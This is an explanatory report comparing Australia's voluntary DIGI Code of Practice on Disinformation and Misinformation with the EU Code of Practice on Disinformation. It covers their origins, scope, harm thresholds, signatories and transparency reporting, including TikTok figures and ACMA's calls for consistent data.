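# Australia's DIGI disinformation code compared with the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation

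## How the Australian code grew out of the EU's 2018 code

DIGI's *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* (2021) is a voluntary code in which technology companies set out what they will do about false and misleading content on their services. DIGI (the Digital Industry Group Inc.), a non-profit association that advocates for the digital industry in Australia, published the code on 22 February 2021 and has administered it since. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, monitors the code and reports on it to the government. ACMA has no power to enforce compliance, according to its public guidance page *Online disinformation and misinformation*.

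DIGI modelled the Australian code in part on the 2018 *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, which was also voluntary. Online platforms and the advertising industry drafted the EU code in a forum convened by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU signatories rewrote their code in 2022, and in 2025 it became part of the framework of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law that sets duties for online platforms. The Australian code is not backed by a law of this kind.

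Disinformation here means false or misleading content that someone spreads deliberately or by deceptive means, such as a network of fake accounts. Misinformation is false or misleading content that can cause harm even if the person sharing it means none, as when someone passes on a bogus cure for a virus and believes in it. However, ACMA has used "misinformation" as an umbrella term, and the rewritten EU code uses "disinformation" as one.

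Both codes began as self-regulation, in which an industry writes and administers its own rules and faces no legal penalty for breaking them. Under co-regulation, industry still helps to write the rules, but a public authority backs them with legal powers.

The main dates are:

- October 2018: Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations sign the 2018 EU code.
- December 2019: the Australian government asks digital platforms to write a voluntary code.
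- February 2021: DIGI publishes the Australian code.
- June 2022: the EU signatories deliver the Strengthened Code, on the 16th of the month according to the European Commission's *2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation* page.
- December 2022: DIGI revises the Australian code after a first review.
- Late 2024: an Australian bill for a co-regulatory system collapses. It would have given ACMA enforcement powers, and its failure left DIGI's code as the only instrument of its kind in the country, as the UTS Centre for Media Transition (2025) pointed out.
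- July 2025: the Strengthened Code takes effect under the DSA as the Code of Conduct on Disinformation.
- September 2025: DIGI opens a second review. Its main question, UTS (2025) reported, is whether to take misinformation out of the code again.
- March 2026: EU signatories publish their first reports since the change of status, which the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) notice announced.
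- 2026: ACMA makes its fifth annual report to government and asks for more consistent data from the seven remaining signatories, according to Telecompaper's *ACMA calls for more consistent reporting under Australian disinformation code*.

### From a competition inquiry to an industry code

The Australian code began with the Digital Platforms Inquiry, which the competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), finished in 2019. The ACCC recommended that a regulator monitor misinformation and the quality of online news (Recommendation 14) and that there be a mandatory code on complaints about disinformation (Recommendation 15). According to the law firm Bird & Bird's summary, *Digital Platforms and Responding to the 'fake news' crisis*, the mandatory code would apply to platforms with more than a million monthly users in Australia. Under this co-regulatory model,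 an independent regulator would register and enforce the code, with powers to gather information and impose sanctions large enough to deter breaches.

In December 2019, before DIGI began writing the code, the government dropped the enforcement powers and instead asked the major platforms for a voluntary code to cover both recommendations. It told ACMA to oversee the drafting and report by June 2021, and kept the option of further reform after that. Its response also named the EU code as an example the Australian drafters should learn from.

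ACMA set out its expectations in June 2020. Its *Misinformation and news quality on digital platforms in Australia* (2020) examines the 2018 EU code fairly closely. ACMA liked that a single code applied to all signatories, because this let the Commission compare them, and that each platform was free to find its own solutions. It also recorded that European critics were already complaining that the code had no clear commitments, measurable objectives or enforcement tool, and that researchers were not getting the data they needed.

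ACMA itself objected to the scope. During the bushfires of 2019–20, Australians had seen old photographs presented as new ones and a theory that someone had lit the fires to make way for a Sydney to Melbourne train line. False claims about COVID-19 followed. Some people who shared such material believed it, and it is hard in practice to tell who does. ACMA therefore wanted the code to cover all harmful misinformation, with responses in proportion to the risk. It proposed an "outcomes-based" code, in which signatories agree on results and choose their own measures. It warned that "efforts to simply rebadge existing codes" would not be adequate.

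DIGI then commissioned the Centre for Media Transition at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) to help prepare the code and write a background paper. The centre's *Discussion Paper on an Australian Voluntary Code of Practice for Disinformation* came out on 19 October 2020, alongside DIGI's draft. The centre used the EU code as a reference point because most of the likely Australian signatories operated internationally and some had already made commitments consistent with it. Three of DIGI's four founding members, Google, Facebook and Twitter, were original signatories of the EU code (the fourth was Verizon Media).

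The centre suggested that the drafters look at overlaps with existing Australian law, for instance where disinformation is also hate speech, rather than simply copy the EU code. It reasoned that the EU code has to work across many national legal systems, while Australia is a single jurisdiction. It also asked whether the definition of disinformation should include intention. The draft was titled "Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation", and the final version, published in February 2021, added "and Misinformation". Eight platforms had adopted the code when ACMA reported to the government that June.

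### The 2018 and 2021 texts side by side

The EU code groups its 15 substantive commitments under five areas. The Australian code has seven objectives, which include all five of the EU's areas.

| 2018 EU code | Australian code, February 2021 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny of ad placements | Objective 2: disrupt advertising and monetisation incentives for disinformation | Almost the same list of tools |
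| Political and issue-based advertising | Objective 5: improve public awareness of the source of political advertising | One definition covers parties and issue campaigns; no mention of amounts spent |
| Integrity of services | Objective 3: integrity and security of services and products | Same focus on fake accounts and bots |
| Empowering consumers | Objective 4: help consumers make better informed choices | Adds support for fact-checkers as an example |
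| Empowering the research community | Objective 6: support strategic research | Adds conditions on what counts as good-faith research |
| No separate area; safeguards appear only among the code's purposes | Objective 1: safeguards against harms from disinformation and misinformation | New, and compulsory for every signatory |
| No separate area; annual reports come under monitoring | Objective 7: publicise the measures taken | Reporting becomes an objective |

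The Australian code repeats some passages of the EU code almost word for word. On advertising, both codes suggest brand-safety tools, outside verification companies, help for advertisers in assessing where they buy space, and access to accounts so that advertisers can check where their ads ran. Both also include a promise not to "prohibit or discourage good faith research" and an annual event for academics. Signatories to either code can choose their commitments and withdraw at any time by giving notice.

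The 2018 EU code opposes government pressure on signatories to delete lawful content merely because someone thinks it is false, and says signatories should not adopt voluntary policies of doing so. DIGI kept the provision on government pressure but dropped the one on voluntary policies, so Australian signatories may remove lawful falsehoods but have no duty to.

The Australian code's biggest addition is misinformation. The EU code defined disinformation as "verifiably false or misleading information" that was created and spread for economic gain or to deceive the public, and that might cause public harm. This excluded posts by someone who sincerely believed in a bogus cure. The Australian code covers those posts if they are likely to cause "imminent and serious" harm. DIGI also changed the definition of disinformation to depend on how content spreads rather than on the motive behind it. Content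 qualifies if it spreads through "inauthentic behaviours", such as spam or automated accounts, and is likely to cause harm. A platform can observe behaviour more easily than it can prove intent, so this seems a sensible answer to the problem that ACMA and UTS had both raised.

However, the Australian definition limits the reach of Objective 2, on advertising money, which covers only disinformation. A website might run false health stories for the ad revenue, under its own name and without bots. Under the European definition, this is disinformation because of the economic motive. Under the Australian one, it looks more like misinformation, in which case Objective 2 does not apply.

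The other two additions follow ACMA's model more closely. The code groups ten outcomes under the seven objectives, and the measures listed for each outcome are mostly examples. The 2018 EU code had no commitment that every signatory had to accept, but all Australian signatories must accept the core of Objective 1, which is to reduce the risk of harm, and must publish an annual report. For this core commitment, the code lists 13 possible measures, from labelling false content to suspending accounts, but does not require any particular one.

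DIGI mostly left out the parts of the EU code that involved outsiders. The EU signatories had promised to choose an objective third party to review their annual reports, and to invite the Commission to meetings about how the code was working. The Australian rules on administration have no equivalent commitments. They provide for a sub-committee of signatories and independent members that meets every six months, a complaints facility that the signatories were to set up within six months, and periodic reviews with input from ACMA and others. Advertising associations, which had signed the EU code and promised reports on their members' behalf, have no role in the Australian one. DIGI also added an exclusion for private messaging that the EU code does not have, although ACMA had specifically wanted large WhatsApp groups in scope.

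### What the European reviews of 2020 had found

DIGI based its draft on the 2018 EU code, whose faults were already public. Three reviews of that code appeared between May and September 2020, before DIGI released the draft.

The first assessment came from the European Regulators Group for Audiovisual Media Services (ERGA), a group of national media regulators that advises the Commission. Its members had monitored the code in 13 countries during 2019. ERGA (2020) concluded that the measures were too general, so signatories could implement them only partly or not at all, and that too few companies had signed. WhatsApp and Messenger had not joined, and TikTok did so only in June 2020. ERGA still considered the code an important step. Responding in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Disinformation*, the Commission took up the suggestion that a "co-regulatory backstop" might be necessary.

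The consultancy Valdani, Vicari and Associates did the second review for the Commission. According to the Commission's page on the *Study for the assessment of the implementation of the Code of Practice* (2020), the code had established a common framework and the EU should not abandon it, but implementation and monitoring needed to be stronger.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) credits the EU's 2018 code with real changes, including the public libraries of political advertisements that the main platforms introduced before the 2019 European elections. Between March and September 2019, Facebook ran about 444,000 political ads in the EU, worth about €31.5 million, that outsiders could look up. Facebook also acted against more than 600,000 ads a month in March and April 2019, but this figure is harder to interpret because the policies it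 enforced also covered "low quality or disruptive content". Commission staff noted that many of the reported policies were not specifically about disinformation.

They sorted the shortcomings into four groups:

- Platforms applied the code unevenly across services and countries. They often reported global or EU-wide totals, which made it impossible to see what had happened in one member state.
- Key terms had no agreed meaning. Platforms had promised to work out a definition of issue-based advertising, and only Facebook did.
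- The commitments had gaps. They hardly touched purchased followers and likes, for example, and the code had no proper indicators for measuring progress.
- Self-regulation had limits of its own. Companies could stay out, no individual advertiser had joined, and nobody independent was checking the results. The signatories never managed to engage the third-party reviewer they had promised.

The Australian code does reasonably well against this list on definitions. Its glossary covers inauthentic behaviour and political advertising, two of the terms that the European Commission had found poorly defined, and its definition of political advertising includes campaigns on social issues. It postponed the work on indicators, giving signatories six months to agree on a format for later reports. It made little progress on the limits of self-regulation. Joining was still optional, and the code dropped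 the promise of a reviewer, whom the Europeans had failed to find.

### Two verdicts on the Australian code

Chris Cooper, executive director of the advocacy group Reset Tech Australia, said that DIGI had "watered down the failed EU Code" and was hoping Australians would not notice. The group's statement, *Google, Facebook's weak disinformation code sets Australia up to repeat failures*, draws on its submission about the proposed code. The group objected that there was no independent administrator, that no regulator could gather evidence on how algorithms distribute content, and that the high threshold for harm would let through material whose effects build slowly, such as anti-vaccine sentiment. Cooper concluded that "self regulation will not work", and the group wanted the government to make platforms publish a live list of the most viral COVID-19 content.

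The criticism that the final Australian code was "watered down" is right about outside scrutiny. But it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text, which, unlike the European code, covers misinformation and binds every signatory to at least one commitment. Reset Tech Australia also overstated the case against the European model when it said that the Commission had found no evidence of meaningful efforts by platforms. The Commission's staff had listed many faults, but they had also described "significant progress" on the situation before the code. And the government had decided in 2019 not to ask for much of what the group wanted, above all a regulator with powers.

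In *Australia's DIGI Code*, an academic comparison of the two codes, Hurcombe and Meese (2022) took a more favourable view. They found that the Australian code "improves upon the original EU CPD" (the 2018 code). In the same sentence of their abstract, they add that "the original version" had limited accountability measures and notable content exclusions. The wording is ambiguous, but "the original version" most likely means the Australian code as first published. If so, they agree with Reset about accountability but disagree about whether the Australian code improved on the EU's. On scope, the texts of the two codes support Hurcombe and Meese. Based on a recent review of the Australian code, they also suggested that Australia would follow the EU in strengthening regulation. DIGI did revise its code in December 2022, but the bill that would have given ACMA powers to enforce rules in this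 area failed two years later.

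## What the codes cover and who signs them

The EU signatories had already rewritten their code by the time DIGI revised its own in December 2022, and the EU code had become the broader of the two. Scope matters even in a voluntary code because signatories only have to report on what the code covers, and nobody can hold them to anything else.

### Harm and exclusions in the Australian code

The Australian code applies to services that show Australian users search results or content posted by other users. In DIGI's text of February 2021, content on these services counted as misinformation if it was "verifiably false or misleading or deceptive", users were spreading it, and its spread was reasonably likely to cause harm. Harm was the most restrictive condition, because it was defined as an "imminent and serious threat" to democratic processes such as voting, or to public goods such as health,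 public safety and the environment. Disinformation had to meet the same harm condition.

In December 2022, DIGI changed its code's test for harm to a "serious and credible" threat, Gizmodo Australia reported. The threatened harm must still be serious, but it no longer has to be imminent.

UTS (2022) traced the high threshold to the ACCC, which had proposed a threshold of serious public detriment. ACMA wanted a low threshold and asked for misinformation to be included. DIGI included misinformation but kept the threshold high, which UTS called "an uneasy combination". The ACCC had proposed a high threshold because its code would be mandatory and carry heavier penalties than the EU's. That reason does not apply to DIGI's code, which has no penalties.

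The 2021 text also excludes some services and content, whatever harm they might do:

- private messaging, email, and software for organisations, such as cloud storage
- news that comes under a published editorial code
- political advertising and content that a registered party has authorised, apart from the separate commitments on showing who is behind an ad
- satire, good-faith educational material, and content that an Australian government has authorised

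A signatory can still treat excluded content as disinformation if it decides the content clearly meets the definition. It can also apply its own policies to excluded content, but the code does not require it to.

### The EU's umbrella definition

The Strengthened Code has no comparable threshold. Its preamble uses "Disinformation" to cover misinformation, disinformation in the narrower sense, foreign interference in the information space, and influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway an audience by deceptive means.

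Davis, Wilding and Attard (2022) compared the new EU text with the Australian one in *Review of the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation*, the UTS Centre for Media Transition's submission to DIGI's first review. The submission came out a month after the Strengthened Code. They pointed out that the EU signatories had dropped the word "verifiably", so content now only has to be false or misleading. The definitions mention harm only as something the content "can" or "may" cause, without specifying how serious or imminent it must be.

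Measure 18.2 of the Strengthened Code calls for published policies against harmful false information. Platforms may prohibit it, rank it lower or stop recommending it, depending on how severe its effects are, so they don't have to act strongly against every small falsehood. Severity affects what a platform does about content, but not whether the code covers it. Davis and colleagues wanted the same arrangement in Australia. They argued that a high threshold suits a drastic step such as closing an account, but that DIGI had applied it to every measure in the code. Platforms routinely label or demote content that is nowhere near a serious and imminent threat, and those actions fall outside the Australian code.

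The EU's Strengthened Code does not exclude professional news. It covers both political and issue-based advertising, with measures on labelling ads, checking advertisers' identity and keeping searchable ad libraries. In Australia, DIGI explained in 2022 that its definition of political advertising was meant for campaigns tied to a formal process such as an election or referendum, not for general advocacy. Davis and colleagues agreed with this narrow reading, but their reason was that political advertising is mostly exempt from the Australian code, so a wider definition would have exempted more ads.

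The two codes differ most plainly on messaging. Commitment 25 of the EU's Strengthened Code calls for messaging services to help users judge what they receive and to limit viral forwarding, without weakening encryption. Meta has signed the EU code for WhatsApp and Messenger, and Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026) still lists both as covered services. Meta has also signed the Australian code, but that code excludes private messaging, so it covers neither service.

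DIGI objected on privacy grounds. It saw no need for platforms to undertake "voluntary intrusive monitoring" of private communications, according to InnovationAus' *Big Tech to review voluntary misinformation code*. However, a cap on how many people can receive a forwarded message works without anyone reading it, as Davis and colleagues pointed out, and so do tools that let users report a message. WhatsApp had already announced limits on forwarding in January 2019. DIGI's objection would be a good argument against a code that required platforms to read messages, but not against these measures.

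### A vaccine rumour and a suspended news channel

Suppose a parent posts that a childhood vaccine causes infertility, and believes it. One such post does very little, but thousands over several years might lower vaccination rates enough for a disease to return.

Under the 2021 Australian test, a platform could fairly say that the post posed no imminent threat and so fell outside the code. DIGI defended this result. Comms Room's *Voluntary misinformation code's first review launched* quotes its argument that platforms find it "extremely difficult" to foresee when an accumulation of posts will cause harm that may be decades away. Davis and colleagues accepted the difficulty but did not think it justified excluding slow harms, since worries about the gradual decline of democratic debate were a large part of why governments had taken up the subject. They suggested that signatories write shared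 guidelines for assessing risk.

The 2022 wording gives the vaccine post a better chance of being covered, but may not settle whether it is. ACMA (2023) judged that the new definition "better captures cumulative effects over time". Under the 2021 definition of misinformation, the test is whether the spread of the content is reasonably likely to cause harm. A platform could still decide that the post fails this test if it looks at one post at a time, but would probably decide that the test is met if it looks at the rumour as a whole. The Strengthened Code covers the post from the start, so the platform only has to decide what to do about it.

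In August 2021, YouTube suspended Sky News Australia for a week for breaking its policy on COVID-19 misinformation. The Australian code excluded professional news, so it neither required nor prevented the suspension. Google, which owns YouTube, acted under its own terms of service and did not have to account for the decision under the code. Davis and colleagues used the case to argue that the exclusion does not protect the press, because it leaves platforms free to treat news as they like. They proposed bringing news into the code and giving publishers time to correct their content, a review of the platform's decision and a public explanation.

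The argument is strong, but the case only partly supports it. DIGI accepts complaints about material breaches of the code, not about individual items of content, according to its *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation Review* (2025) page. Even if the code had covered news, Sky News could have complained about Google's general policy but not about its own suspension. Davis and colleagues acknowledged this limit elsewhere in their submission. Under the Strengthened Code, Google would report on a similar policy in Europe, but the code's definitions would not determine whether a particular suspension was right.

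### What DIGI adopted in December 2022

Davis and colleagues hoped DIGI would use the Strengthened Code as a model. DIGI had published its discussion paper before the EU text came out, but it still had six months to take the text into account.

| Davis and colleagues' recommendation, July 2022 | DIGI's revision, December 2022 |
|---|---|
| Remove "imminent" from the harm test | Adopted |
| Consider lowering the test to "potentially harmful" | Not adopted; the threat must still be serious |
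| Keep misinformation in the code | Adopted |
| Open the code to smaller platforms | Adopted, with lighter reporting for services that have fewer than a million monthly users in Australia |
| Justify each decision not to opt in, and report on every relevant service | Partly adopted; signatories must be clearer about which products their commitments cover |
| Bring in professional news and private messaging | Not adopted |

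ACMA shares the credit with UTS for the changes that DIGI made. In *Digital platforms announce review of disinformation code* (2022), ACMA had also asked for a wider definition of harm and the inclusion of private group messaging. DIGI removed "imminent" from the harm test, as ACMA had recommended to the government in 2021, but changed nothing else in the test. ACMA was not satisfied with the result. In 2023 it was still telling the industry to reconsider the code's scope, according to AdNews' *ACMA on updating the voluntary code on disinformation* (2023).

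### Who signs

The Strengthened Code had 34 signatories in June 2022, more than twice as many as the 2018 EU code. The European Commission's list of 13 February 2025 has 42. Microsoft appears on it three times, as LinkedIn, Microsoft Ads and Bing, so there are 40 separate organisations.

| Kind of signatory | EU code, February 2025 | Australian code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Major platforms and search engines | 7 entries: Google, Meta, TikTok, three for Microsoft, and the trade association DOT Europe | 5: Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok |
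| Smaller or specialised platforms | 4, including Twitch and Vimeo | 2: Redbubble, Twitch |
| Advertising industry | 4 | None |
| Fact-checkers | 7 | None |
| Civil society and research groups | 11, including Reporters Without Borders | None |
| Technology suppliers | 9, including Adobe and NewsGuard | 1: Adobe |

The EU code has about five times as many signatories, but this overstates how much more of the internet it covers. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok have signed both codes. Apple has signed the Australian code but is not on the EU list. Most of the EU code's additional signatories are outside organisations that check facts, study platforms, or buy and measure advertising. They sign commitments that fit their own work, and a trade association's signature does not bind its members. These organisations matter more to how the code is run than to how much it covers, because signatories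 sit on its permanent Task-force, which the Commission chairs and which also includes media regulators and researchers. Davis and colleagues wanted DIGI to recruit more widely too, for example among advertising technology companies and online marketplaces.

Membership of the Australian code has hardly grown since mid-2021, when it had eight companies. One was Twitter, which has since left both codes. The code had nine members in September 2024, according to InnovationAus' *Watchdog lashes platforms’ ‘patchy’ misinformation data again*, and eight a year later. MLex's *Big Tech platforms block 'millions of fake accounts' in Australia* (2026), a summary of DIGI's June 2026 annual report, names only seven, which are the companies in the table except Adobe.

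It is unclear why Adobe is missing. ACMA's *Summary 4th report to government* includes it among the signatories with commitments for 2025, so it had been expected to stay for at least another reporting year. Adobe's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the EU code, restates the company's support for that code's aims, so it has not given up on codes of this kind. One possible explanation is that the Australian code never suited Adobe well, since the company had acknowledged that its services fell outside the code's scope, although people can use them to make disinformation.

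### How signatories choose their commitments

Both codes let signatories choose which commitments to adopt. In Australia, only the core commitment and the annual report are mandatory. In 2022, ACMA wanted every commitment to apply unless a signatory opted out. DIGI replied that flexibility had been "key to securing the commitment of diverse signatories", and that five of the eight signatories had opted into every commitment anyway.

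Davis and colleagues thought that whether a company has to give a reason for its choice matters more than whether it opts in or out. They thought a company that offers a relevant service should report on it every year, even if only to show that the risk is negligible.

The EU code contains 43 commitments, divided into 128 measures. Each signatory lists the ones it accepts for each of its services in a "subscription document". It agrees to accept all those relevant to its services and to explain why any others are not relevant. Smaller companies can propose lighter measures or a plan for reaching full compliance over time. Very large platforms and search engines also have a legal incentive, because signing up to all the relevant commitments may count as a way of reducing risk under the Digital Services Act.

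However, EU signatories can also drop commitments that they no longer consider relevant or practicable. They must discuss the change with the Task-force and explain it, but the Task-force has no veto under the rules. Before the code came under the DSA in 2025, signatories could revise their subscriptions, and the Commission then assessed the code on the basis of the revised versions. Since the commitments only became auditable on 1 July 2025, a large platform could drop one before any auditor could check whether the platform had kept it.

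The text of the EU code hardly changed during this process, apart from technical amendments and some edits to the preamble. Signatories can choose which of its 43 commitments to make, and each lists its choices in a subscription document. Anyone who compares only the texts of the two codes will therefore overestimate what the EU code requires of a platform that has dropped some commitments.

### Should misinformation stay in the Australian code?

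DIGI opened its second review on 30 September 2025 by asking whether the code should cover only disinformation, which would narrow it considerably. In its discussion paper, DIGI (2025) refers to the government's failed 2024 bill and to how the debate over it exposed the difficulty of protecting democratic processes while keeping political discussion open.

DIGI's case rests on the idea that truth is often contested. The 2021 code already warned that people use words like "misinformation" to attack opponents on questions where reasonable people disagree. Disinformation, as DIGI defines it, avoids much of this problem because a platform can look for fake accounts and coordinated posting without having to judge a political argument. DIGI also raised the question in 2022, noting that the ACCC had recommended covering only disinformation and that a survey suggested the public was mainly concerned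 about falsehoods spread deliberately.

Davis and colleagues had answered the point about the ACCC at the time. The ACCC was designing a mandatory code and worried about government deciding which news is trustworthy, a role that a voluntary code does not give it. The Australian code also doesn't require platforms to remove lawful falsehoods or tell users whether a post is true. Platforms act against misinformation anyway, so taking it out of the code would only end their duty to account for what they do. The UTS Centre for Media Transition took the same side in 2025, replying that platforms have a responsibility to act on misinformation.

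Other academics also objected. Notley, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Submission to the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation*, argued strongly against narrowing the code. Bailo, Flew and colleagues (2025), in *Submission to the 2025 Review of the Australian Code of Practice*, wanted a more thorough redesign. They argued that the code combines two kinds of harm that need different policies. One is the harm to individuals who see dangerous content. Their argument suggests DIGI may be right that the present scope is awkward, but it is not obviously a reason to delete half of it.

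Limiting the Australian code to disinformation would exclude more people than the word suggests. The code would no longer cover a parent who shares a vaccine rumour they believe. It would also no longer cover someone who invents the rumour to sell supplements and posts it openly, because the Australian definition of disinformation does not depend on motive. The EU code covers both.

Public consultation closed on 3 November 2025. DIGI gave the first sign of an outcome in June 2026, when its annual report said that updated rules would follow that year. According to MLex, the updated rules will require platforms to explain their algorithms better, label AI-generated content and formally support the integrity of elections. MLex's summary does not mention any decision on whether misinformation stays in the code.

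## What signatories must report

Platforms that sign either code agree to publish reports on what they have done. Outsiders have little other evidence of whether a platform has kept its commitments. In Australia, signatories report once a year and largely choose which figures to include. In the EU, the largest platforms report every six months and fill in a common template.

### The Australian report

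An Australian report covers one calendar year. Reset.Tech Australia's *Regulating for Transparency* (2024), a briefing that came out of a roundtable of 20 academics and civil society experts, gives the steps:

1. The platform writes up what it did between January and December, using a template in an appendix to the code.
2. It sends the report to DIGI in the first quarter of the following year.
3. An independent expert reviews the report.
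4. DIGI publishes all the reports in May.

The first reports came out in May 2021, three months after the code. According to DIGI's *Transparency reporting* page, Hal Crawford reviewed the reports until 2024 and wrote best-practice guidelines for signatories, and Shaun Davies reviewed the 2025 reports. In 2024, DIGI had the guidelines updated so that signatories are asked to explain major policy changes and provide information about AI-generated falsehoods.

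ACMA has observed that checking the data appears to be outside the reviewer's role, and Reset.Tech Australia found no sign of significant data testing. The guidelines encourage brevity, which some platforms have cited to justify unclear reports.

Services with fewer than a million monthly users in Australia file one initial report and update it only when something material changes. The code doesn't require signatories to publish their user numbers, so outsiders often can't tell which reporting rule applies to a given signatory.

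The template is organised by the code's outcomes, such as giving users a way to report content. Under each outcome, the signatory describes its measures and can add any figures it thinks relevant, but it doesn't have to add any. In their May 2024 reports, Redbubble, an online marketplace for artists, gave no Australian figures for nine of the outcomes it had signed up to, and Google gave none for four.

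### The EU template

The EU code attaches its reporting requirements to individual measures. Commitment 21, on helping users to identify disinformation, shows how this works. In TikTok's EU report for July to December 2025, the entry has four parts:

- **New steps.** The template asks whether the platform did anything new in the period. TikTok answered yes and listed, among other things, eight media literacy campaigns before elections.
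- **Plans.** It then asks whether the platform will do more in the next six months.
- **A qualitative reporting element.** This is a set question that the platform answers in words. TikTok named its 13 fact-checking partners and explained what happens to a video after they have rated it.
- **Service level indicators.** These are the numbers, in a table with a row for each country and a note on how TikTok calculated them.

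Under the EU Code, very large platforms and search engines report every six months on the commitments they have accepted, and other signatories report once a year. Signatories publish all the reports on a public website, the Transparency Centre. The reports also have separate chapters on crises, such as the war in Ukraine, and on elections.

A third kind of measurement, the structural indicator, is meant to show how much disinformation there is across platforms and whether the code as a whole is reducing it. Individual platforms cannot measure this from their own records, so under Commitment 41 signatories agree to set up a working group to develop structural indicators.

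ACMA has described the EU system as "comprehensive, world leading" and drew on it when it began designing common metrics for Australia.

### TikTok's figures for Australia and Germany

TikTok has signed both codes. In 2024 it removed 20,954 videos in Australia for breaking its misinformation rules, according to ACMA's summary of its fourth report to government. Dudley-Nicholson reported for the news agency AAP, in *YouTube, Meta and TikTok reveal flood of fake content targeting Australians*, that TikTok removed more than 8.4 million videos of all kinds from its Australian platform that year. Misinformation therefore accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the videos removed.

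TikTok reported these EU figures for July to December 2025 under Measure 21.1, which covers labels and fact-checks. Lithuania is included because its results are unusual.

| Figure | Germany | Lithuania | Whole EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos labelled as unverified | 1,945 | 12 | 9,115 |
| Users who did not share a video after seeing the label's warning | 29.86% | 31.90% | 31.26% |
| Misinformation removals that were proactive | 96.93% | 98.99% | 97.70% |
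| Misinformation removals before anyone had viewed the video | 83.42% | 59.21% | 82.24% |
| Misinformation removals within 24 hours | 90.34% | 66.67% | 90.35% |

Germany's 1,945 videos and Australia's 20,954 don't show that TikTok is stricter in Australia, because the two numbers count different actions on different content. TikTok removes a video when fact-checkers find it false, and labels one when they can't confirm the claim either way. The numbers also cover different periods, one of twelve months and the other of six, with a six-month gap between them. The EU report lists action under TikTok's own misinformation policies separately, under Measure 18.2. A count from there would be a better match, but it would still need adjusting for the length of the period and the number of users. TikTok had about 10 million monthly users in Australia in 2022, and TikTok's *Report March 2026* page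 gives the EU total as 178 million.

The same EU table lists the "share of removals" under the misinformation policy, which is 29.76% for Germany. It's not clear what this is a share of. TikTok describes its shares as "relative to the total removals of each policy", but on that basis the misinformation policy would account for 100% of its own removals. The figure is also unlikely to be a share of all removals, given how small that share was in Australia. It is most plausibly a share of removals under a group of related policies, but TikTok's note doesn't specify this.

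The EU figures are much better for comparing one European country with another. TikTok removed 83% of the offending videos in Germany before anyone saw them, but only 59% in Lithuania. It removed 17% of videos containing election falsehoods within a day in Latvia, compared with 94% across the EU. The table doesn't show why these gaps exist, but regulators in Lithuania and Latvia can see them and ask TikTok about them. The global totals that platforms reported under the 2018 EU code would have hidden them.

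Percentages like these would also be useful in Australia, because they don't depend on the size of the country. If TikTok published the same ones for Australia over the same six months, anyone could compare its speed there with its speed in Germany. When ACMA went through the May 2024 reports, it found several figures that platforms had given to the EU and left out of their Australian reports:

- Google's detailed data on views of content that broke its rules
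- Meta's data on how often users gave up resharing a post that carried a fact-check label
- Microsoft's data on how often people saw ratings from NewsGuard, which assesses news sites
- TikTok's data on measures against fake likes and followers

### Five years of ACMA asking for better data

ACMA has made much the same complaint since the early reports. In its submission to DIGI's first review, ACMA (2022) wanted signatories to explain how their measures were reducing harm and to name the internal metrics they used to track progress. A year later, it told the government the reports were "not working to provide transparency", according to InnovationAus' *Big Tech misinformation reports 'not working'*.

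For its third report, *Digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat misinformation and disinformation* (2024), ACMA had great difficulty building trends from the figures in all the signatories' reports since 2021. Meta had reported removing 180,000 pieces of content in 2021 from accounts specific to Australia, but later gave the same number as a global total. TikTok had presented some 2022 figures as Australian that were most likely global. YouTube's removals appeared to rise from 2,000 in 2022 to 20,000 in 2023, but Google had started counting spam and scams together with misinformation and had not explained the change.

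ACMA may have been too generous in citing Microsoft's advertising data as an example of consistent Australian reporting. Microsoft reported rejecting 1.33 billion ads in 2023 for containing or leading to disinformation, or about 50 for every person in Australia. It said its expansion into new international markets may have contributed to the growth, which would be hard to explain if the figure covered only Australia.

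No signatory had set key performance indicators, which are targets a company can measure itself against. ACMA gave the example of removing all rule-breaking content within 48 hours. Without targets, readers can't tell whether a company considers its results good or bad. Crawford, DIGI's own reviewer, was also frustrated and wrote that improvement of the reporting system "has stalled". One major signatory had refused to give figures for more than one year at a time because it would then have to explain the changes. Crawford replied that explaining them was the purpose of the reports.

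ACMA responded by drafting a measurement framework. Signatories would describe their policies in a standard form, report the same metrics every year, and then set their own targets for those metrics. The first version covered only the code's objectives on reducing harm and the integrity of services. ACMA hired the consultancy Moonshot to test the metrics.

Moonshot's *Metrics validation* (2024) assessed 68 metrics against 15 services, including some whose owners had not signed the code, such as Reddit and Snapchat. Most of the services could probably supply the data. Search engines were the main exception, since many of the metrics concern user accounts, which search results don't have. TikTok had already given the EU or DIGI figures similar to 42 of the metrics, compared with 17 for Facebook and YouTube and five for Bing. These findings make it hard to argue that social media companies are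 technically unable to report common metrics.

Moonshot also wanted ACMA to use means rather than medians. Suppose five false posts reach 100, 100, 200, 300 and 1,000,000 people. The median is 200, which makes the problem look trivial. The mean is about 200,000 because it reflects the one post that went viral and probably did most of the harm.

Moonshot found "no feasible pathway to independent verification" of platforms' reports. Only the platform knows what it removed before anyone saw it, which rule a post broke, or how many users complained. The tools that platforms offer researchers rarely sort data by country. ACMA had also wanted Moonshot to collect baseline Australian data, but they dropped the plan because of serious obstacles. Better templates would therefore make Australian reports easier to compare, but would not show whether they are true. Research by Reset.Tech Australia from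 2023 and 2024 gives some reason to doubt that they always are, as it found "strong discrepancies" involving statements in platforms' transparency reports.

In 2025, ACMA counted the datasets in the latest reports. It noted which were specific to Australia and which of those covered at least three years, the minimum needed to see much of a trend.

| Signatory | All datasets | Australian datasets | Australian datasets covering three or more years |
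|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 60 | 45 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 49 | 31 | 25 |
| TikTok | 24 | 23 | 0 |
| Apple | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Meta | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Redbubble | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Twitch | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Adobe | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 170 | 117 | 27 |

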